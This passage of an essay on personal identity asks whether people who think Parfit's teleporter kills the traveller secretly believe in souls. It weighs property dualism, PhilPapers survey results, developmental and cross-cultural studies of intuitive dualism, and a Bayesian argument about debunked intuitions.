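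The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin holds a position between bundles and traditional souls. She believes that each of us is a single immaterial subject who lasts through time, but not that this subject can exist independently. She calls this *subject-body dualism* instead of substance dualism, to avoid suggesting that a mind could exist without its body. Her subjects are souls if a soul is any immaterial thing that lasts and is you, but not if a soul has to be able to leave the body. Most of what the traveller wants from a soul depends on its lasting, so for his purposes her view belongs with belief in souls. However, her view doesn't settle what happens in the cubicle. Even if a subject needs some body or other, we would still have to know whether it could change bodies, and whether it could survive an hour without one.

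### Two property dualists at the cubicle

It is tempting to think that if consciousness isn't physical, the teleporter must leave it behind, since the machine copies only cells. But the laws that property dualists use to link brain states to experiences apply to kinds of brain state, wherever they occur. The reasoning about the replica is then straightforward:

1. Whenever a brain is in a certain physical state, there is an experience of a certain kind.
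2. The replica's brain is in the same kind of state as the traveller's was.
3. So the replica has the same kind of experience.

The laws are the same on Mars as on Earth. (John Foster has suggested that some laws linking minds and brains might apply only to particular people. If so, the traveller's law might not cover the replica, but this is an unusual view.)

The laws don't specify who has the experience, so two people can accept all of them and still disagree about whether the traveller survives, without contradicting themselves or appealing to a soul. One might say that the traveller was an animal with non-physical feelings, and that this animal has been destroyed and a new one with the same kinds of feelings is looking at Mars. The other might say that the traveller has arrived because his memories and character continue in the replica.

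A reviewer of Lycan's paper suggested a further reason for a property dualist to care about the brain. The dualist can explain why your mental life continues from day to day by saying that it depends on the same brain throughout. Saying that it depends on the same soul doesn't explain very much. This makes the brain a natural choice for a property dualist who thinks the teleporter kills you, though it doesn't prove that you need your old brain to survive.

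The table shows how the main views about persons combine with views about consciousness. "Property dualism" here means the version that denies souls, and "souls" means lasting immaterial things.

| What survival requires | Ordinary trip to Mars | With physicalism | With property dualism | With souls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same body or brain | Traveller dies | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent, for example if a soul can't outlast its brain |
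| The same psychology, by any reliable cause | Traveller survives | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent if a person can change souls, as Locke thought |
| A further fact that isn't about souls | Not settled | Depends on what "physicalism" means | Consistent | Consistent if you aren't your soul |
| The same soul | Depends where the soul goes | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Nothing, because nobody lasts | Nobody was there to survive | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent if you are your soul |

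Most of the inconsistent combinations are obvious. You can't say that survival requires a soul, deny that there are any souls, and still expect to be here tomorrow. (Someone could accept the requirement and conclude that nobody ever survives, but that is really the view that nobody lasts.)

Physicalism is less obviously compatible with a further fact. Many physicalists think the physical facts guarantee all the others, so any world that matched ours particle for particle would match it in every way. Merricks and Langford think two such worlds could differ in who is who, so they can't be physicalists in this strict sense. But they can still say that everything in the world is made of matter, which is all some people mean by physicalism. A property dualist has less trouble, because she already denies that the physical facts guarantee all the others. She could think there is a further fact about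 who feels a pain, just as there is about how it feels.

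## Do people who think the teleporter kills believe in souls?

A physicalist can consistently say that the traveller dies, but people don't always reach a verdict for the reasons that would justify it. Perhaps most of those who refuse to press the button are picturing a soul left behind on Earth, and mention brains and organisms only when somebody challenges them. We can test this causal version of the charge. If it is right, people who believe in souls should say "death" more often than people who don't, and experiments designed to uncover unspoken beliefs should reveal a belief in souls.

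### What philosophers answer

In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, asked professional philosophers thirty questions, including "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" Carroll (2009) reported in *Who Are You?* that 337 of the 931 respondents (36 per cent) accepted or leaned towards survival and 290 (31 per cent) towards death. The remaining 304 gave some other answer or none.

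By 2020, when PhilPapers repeated the exercise, death was ahead. The figures below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

| Question in 2020 | Main answers | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Teleporter (new matter) | Death 40%, survival 35% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading | Death 54%, survival 27% | 1,016 |
| Personal identity | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15% | 1,615 |
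| Mind | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% | 1,733 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8% | 1,020 |

The 2009 results can't be compared directly with those of the second poll, which covered many more departments and whose percentages leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the topic. Among comparable departments, with the answers counted as they were in 2009, survival stayed at 36 per cent while death rose from 31 to 34 per cent.

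Almost twice as many philosophers chose death as chose dualism. Many of those dualists probably don't believe in souls, since the answer "dualism" also covers property dualism. But some believers in souls may have avoided the label. Twelve people wrote in "hylomorphism", Aristotle's and Aquinas's theory. We can't subtract one percentage from the other, because many fewer people answered the question about consciousness. If everyone had answered both questions, we could conclude that at least 18 of every 40 philosophers who chose death were not dualists.

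The question about physicalism is more useful, because PhilPapers put it to all 1,785 respondents, along with the one about the teleporter. The percentages work out at 631 people for death and 556 for non-physicalism. Even if every non-physicalist chose death, that leaves

631 − 556 = 75

people who chose death without endorsing non-physicalism. Similarly, 308 people favoured the biological view of personal identity and 240 the further-fact view, which makes 548 at most. So at least 83 people chose death without favouring either view. Some of them may agree with Peter Unger that your psychology has to continue in the same brain.

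These are minimums, and the true numbers are probably much larger. But we can't tell from the totals whether any physicalist chose death. There were 900 physicalists, and the other 885 respondents could account for all 631 votes for death. To find out whether they did, we need each person's answers to both questions.

### Which beliefs go with "death"?

PhilPapers published correlations, which measure how closely two sets of answers go together on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that they don't tend to rise or fall together. According to PhilPapers' *Correlations*, accepting an answer counts as 2, leaning towards it as 1, leaning towards a rival as −1 and accepting a rival as −2. Most other answers count as 0.

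According to PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, the belief most strongly correlated with survival in 2009 was the psychological view of personal identity, at 0.375. Squaring that figure shows that a linear relationship between the two sets of answers accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in either. Many philosophers who think that psychology matters must have doubts about the teleporter, presumably because they disagree about what has to cause psychological continuity.

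The next strongest link was between believing that the teleporter kills and accepting the A-theory of time, the view that the present moment is objectively special (0.145). Believing that people survive the teleporter was also linked to the view that laws of nature are only regularities (0.143), and believing that it kills was linked to a view about moral motivation (0.103).

The list includes correlations down to 0.1, but none between views on the teleporter and non-physicalism, belief in God or the possibility of zombies. A correlation of 0.1 would account for only 1 per cent of the variation. If philosophers mostly rejected the teleporter because they believed in souls, we would expect a much stronger link than that, and we wouldn't expect their views about time to predict their answer better than their views about the mind.

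This evidence is inconclusive, because PhilPapers left out some pairs that it considered redundant or trivial. The pairing of the biological view with death is also missing from the list, though the two are very likely related. PhilPapers may have considered it redundant given the link between the psychological view and survival. No listed pair makes the pairing of non-physicalism with the teleporter redundant in this way, so the link between those two is probably weak, but we can't be certain.

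Non-physicalists were more likely than others to hold the further-fact view (0.23), so dualism does seem to affect what philosophers think survival is. It may have little effect on their verdict about the teleporter because dualists disagree about whether a soul would go to Mars.

In 2020, views on the teleporter correlated most strongly with views on mind uploading, at 0.65. The published list of the strongest correlations stops at about 0.35 and again doesn't pair the teleporter with physicalism or dualism, so any link between them could be at most moderate.

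The answers about uploading are also some evidence against the charge. Neither machine sends a soul anywhere, so someone worried only about the soul should worry equally about both. Yet 54 per cent chose death for uploading, compared with 40 per cent for the teleporter. Many philosophers apparently care whether the new brain is alive, perhaps because they doubt that a computer would be conscious. The two groups of respondents weren't quite the same, but a gap of 14 points is large.

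One small result points the other way. Specialists in medieval philosophy, who are more often theists than their colleagues, were somewhat less likely to think people survive uploading (−0.16). But this result is ambiguous, because medieval philosophers such as Aquinas thought a human being needs a body as well as a soul.

None of these figures would reveal a belief that people don't know they have. A philosopher who chooses "physicalism" but unknowingly pictures the self as a soul is counted the same as one who doesn't. But we should be wary of guessing who has such beliefs. Bourget and Chalmers (2013) found in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* that philosophers had quite inaccurate ideas about which views were common in their profession. They are unlikely to be better at guessing beliefs that their colleagues don't know they have.

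### What does everyone else say?

Philosophers have usually read Parfit, so we may not learn much from their answers about ordinary people's first reactions. In a study published in 2010, Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno asked people without philosophical training, in general terms, what someone in the future would need in order to be the same person as them. Participants tended to mention memory, personality and other psychological features.

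Nichols and Bruno also used a case based on one by Bernard Williams. Doctors wipe out a patient's memories and the rest of his distinctive psychology, and then give him painful injections. Most people said he would feel the pain, which suggests that he survives without his psychology. But when Nichols and Bruno pointed out the conflict, people mostly kept their general view that psychology matters.

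The general answers seem closer to Locke's view than to Descartes's. That is a problem for the charge, because someone who thinks memory and character are what count has a reason to expect to wake up on Mars. The answers about the injections are harder to interpret. People might think the patient survives because his soul is still there, but they might equally think he survives because the man on the operating table is the same living human being.

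In 2018 Sara Weaver and John Turri tested most philosophers' assumption that one person can't be in two places at once. In their duplication studies, participants consistently judged that the same person was in two places. These people would presumably not be shocked by Robin Hanson's remark that a hundred copies would all be him. They may have meant only that the copies were qualitatively identical. But if they meant that the copies were literally one person, the horror of the teleporter that Parfit and Bensinger try to explain is less common than philosophers assume.

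People's fear of death can also conflict with their beliefs about the self. *Death and the Self* (2018), by Nichols, Nina Strohminger and others, compared American, Hindu and Buddhist groups. The Tibetan monks in the study denied most firmly that a lasting self exists, and said this belief helped them cope with death. Yet they reported more fear of death than the other groups, and were less willing to give up some of their own life so that a stranger could live longer.

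This is perhaps the best evidence that someone could sincerely reject the self and still fear the teleporter. It fits Parfit's experience, since his own belief in a further fact came back whenever he forgot the arguments against it. But the study doesn't show why the fear persists. The monks might still believe in a soul without realizing it, or they might fear death only because they evolved to avoid it, just as a rabbit runs from a fox without any theory of what it would lose.

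### Copying a hamster

The experiments closest to the teleporter test what people expect a duplicating machine to copy. In 2012 the psychologists Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Paul Bloom showed five- and six-year-old children a live hamster. They told the children about its hidden physical features, such as a marble in its stomach, and gave the hamster experiences, such as looking at a picture the child had drawn. Then they put the hamster into a machine that used a conjuring trick to make it appear that a second, identical hamster had been produced.

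The children were more likely to say that the second hamster had the physical features than the memories. In a further study, they thought the machine was less likely to copy memories than events recorded by a camera. So they weren't just doubting that the machine could copy information.

In 2015, Matthias Forstmann and Pascal Burgmer reported a similar pattern among adults. Their participants imagined a machine that made an exact physical copy of a person and judged that the copy was more likely to share the person's physical properties than the mental ones. Forstmann and Burgmer concluded that adults are "intuitive mind-body dualists", even if many of them would reject dualism on reflection.

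These findings support the popular charge most. Parfit's story assumes that the replica has all of the traveller's memories and character. Readers who don't take this in may picture someone stepping out on Mars with the right face but an empty or unfamiliar mind. They would naturally say that the traveller had died, partly because of a dualist way of thinking.

But the children's answers have another explanation. The second hamster had only just come out of the machine, so it had never seen the drawing. If you can remember something only if you were there, the children were right to say that it didn't remember the drawing, however perfect its brain was. As we have seen, many philosophers also deny that copied memories are real memories. The marble is different, because whether an animal has a marble in its stomach doesn't depend on the animal's history. The comparison with a camera doesn't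 fully rule out this explanation, because nobody supposes that a camera containing a picture of a party remembers the party.

A fairer test would ask about physical features that depend on the past, as memories do, such as whether the second hamster had a scar from a fight with a cat. A child might say that it had the mark but had never been in a fight. If children treated scars like memories, their answers would reflect a concern with history rather than a belief in immaterial minds.

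The hamster studies also measure what people think a copy is like, and don't directly measure what they think it takes to survive. Neither belief determines the other. An animalist can think that every memory will arrive on Mars and that the traveller will still be dead, while someone else can think that the traveller will survive but lose most of their memories on the way.

An earlier experiment suggests where a concern with *this* particular individual might come from. In 2008 Hood and Bloom used a similar trick to "copy" toys and other objects. Children were less willing to accept a copy of the blanket or soft toy they slept with than a copy of an ordinary toy. In another study, children often valued an object more if they thought it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II than if they thought it was an exact copy, much as adults value their own wedding rings over replicas.

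People don't have to think that a wedding ring has a soul to want the original rather than a perfect copy. A child might think that a teddy bear has a soul, but is less likely to think so of the Queen's cutlery. People care about particular things and where they have been. If we care about original rings and manuscripts in this way, it isn't surprising that many of us feel the same about our mothers and ourselves. This attachment to originals is a second possible cause of the verdict that the traveller dies, and it appears in children at about the same age as the supposed dualism.

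### Are we born dualists?

The cognitive scientist Iris Berent has done the most in recent years to defend the idea that dualism comes naturally. In one test, she asks people which of a person's traits would appear in an exact replica of the body, and in another, which would continue after death. People tend to say that thoughts are unlikely to appear in the replica but likely to outlast the body, as if thoughts were not physical.

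In 2022 Berent, Rachel Theodore and Erick Valencia gave these tests to autistic people, who often find it harder to work out what others are thinking. The autistic participants were more likely than the control group to say that psychological traits would appear in the replica, and they didn't treat thoughts as especially likely to continue after death. Berent argues that dualism arises from a mismatch between our mental system for objects and our mental system for minds. If the system for minds works differently, the mismatch is smaller.

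If the hidden-dualism theory is right, and a dualist instinct causes people to judge that the teleporter kills, autistic people should be less likely than other people to make that judgment. A study could test this by adding one question to Berent's replica test: "Is the replica the same person?"

Other researchers doubt that the answers show anything as definite as belief in a soul. K. Mitch Hodge argued in 2008 that if people were natural Cartesians, they would imagine the dead as pure minds without bodies. But in funeral customs, myths and religious art around the world, the dead usually have faces, wear clothes and recognise their relatives, and families leave food and tools in graves. Even people who say that only the soul survives seem to imagine the dead with some kind of body.

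Michael Barlev and Andrew Shtulman argued more broadly in 2021 that belief in spirits and gods doesn't show that we are inherently dualists. On their account, we start from our understanding of ordinary people, who have both minds and bodies, and then learn from our culture about beings that lack a normal body. The older understanding keeps interfering, which is why people slip into talking as if gods could look in only one direction at a time.

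The largest cross-cultural test came out in the same year. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people in six populations, including several outside the West, which of a dead person's abilities would continue. They found the familiar pattern, in which people think knowledge and desires are more likely to continue than hunger or hearing. But in every population, most participants usually answered that the ability stopped at death. Barrett's team concluded that our default is closer to materialism, and that dualism is a way of thinking people can learn.

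The disagreement is partly about what to count. Berent and others compare people's answers about mental traits with their answers about physical ones, and these can differ even if most answers are "no". Suppose that 30 per cent of people say that a dead man still loves his wife, and 10 per cent say that he is still hungry. The difference is clear, but 70 per cent think that his love has ended too. Such a difference might show that people find it easier to imagine minds outliving bodies, but it is weak evidence that any particular person who fears the teleporter believes in a soul.

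More recent evidence also suggests that people's views are mixed. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) describes a survey that asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion, such as whether each consists of something physical and whether the physical parts are enough to produce it. People generally gave physicalist answers about digestion, but their answers about consciousness were divided and were associated with how strongly they believed in an immortal soul.

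Many people, then, do treat the mind as less physical than the stomach, and for some of them this goes with religious belief. But a person can think that consciousness isn't physical without having a view about souls, and someone who believes in souls can still expect to step out on Mars. To test the charge directly, researchers would have to ask the same people about both souls and the teleporter. Even better, they could give half the participants a persuasive case for physicalism, check that it had worked, and see whether that half became less likely to say that the traveller dies.

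### If a dualist instinct is to blame

Suppose that somebody runs this experiment and the charge turns out to be right, so that most people who refuse to use the teleporter do so because of a dualist instinct. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. People judge that the teleporter kills because of a dualist instinct.
2. That instinct is unreliable, because there are no souls.
3. So their judgement is no evidence that the teleporter kills.
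4. So the teleporter doesn't kill.

The second step begs the question against dualists, who will say that the instinct responds to something real. Even if we grant it, the last step doesn't follow. If your thermometer is stuck at 39 degrees, its reading is no evidence that you have a fever, but you might still have one.

Probability theory makes this more exact. Let K be the claim that the teleporter kills, and J the fact that people judge that it does. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of K once we know about J are

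P(K | J) / P(not-K | J) = [P(J | K) / P(J | not-K)] × [P(K) / P(not-K)]

If people would make this judgement just as often whether or not it was true, then P(J | K) equals P(J | not-K), the first fraction on the right is 1, and learning their opinion doesn't change the odds. If you thought on other grounds that K was 70 per cent likely, their judgement gives you no reason to revise that figure.

People who have no other grounds for saying that the traveller dies would lose their reason for saying so. That might include many people who have never thought about the question. An animalist wouldn't lose much, because her argument starts from the thinking animal sitting in your chair and doesn't rely on teleporter cases. Her critics would still have to find a flaw in that argument, whatever they had discovered about her instincts.

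The finding could still matter to philosophers who rely on the intuition. If someone argues that the replica can't be you because it seems obvious that he isn't, it is fair to ask why it seems obvious. An animalist might also, without realizing it, have examined the arguments against her view less carefully because she found its conclusion comfortable, which would be a good reason to go through them again.

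The same question applies to people who would happily press the button. They may have the habit Olson described of treating psychological continuity as proof of identity. Many of us have also watched *Star Trek* characters step out of the transporter hundreds of times and carry on with the story. A dualist instinct might even make people more willing, since moving to a new body is easier to imagine if you think of your mind as separate from the old one. None of these causes has much to do with whether people survive, and nobody has shown that they are more reliable than whatever makes other people refuse.
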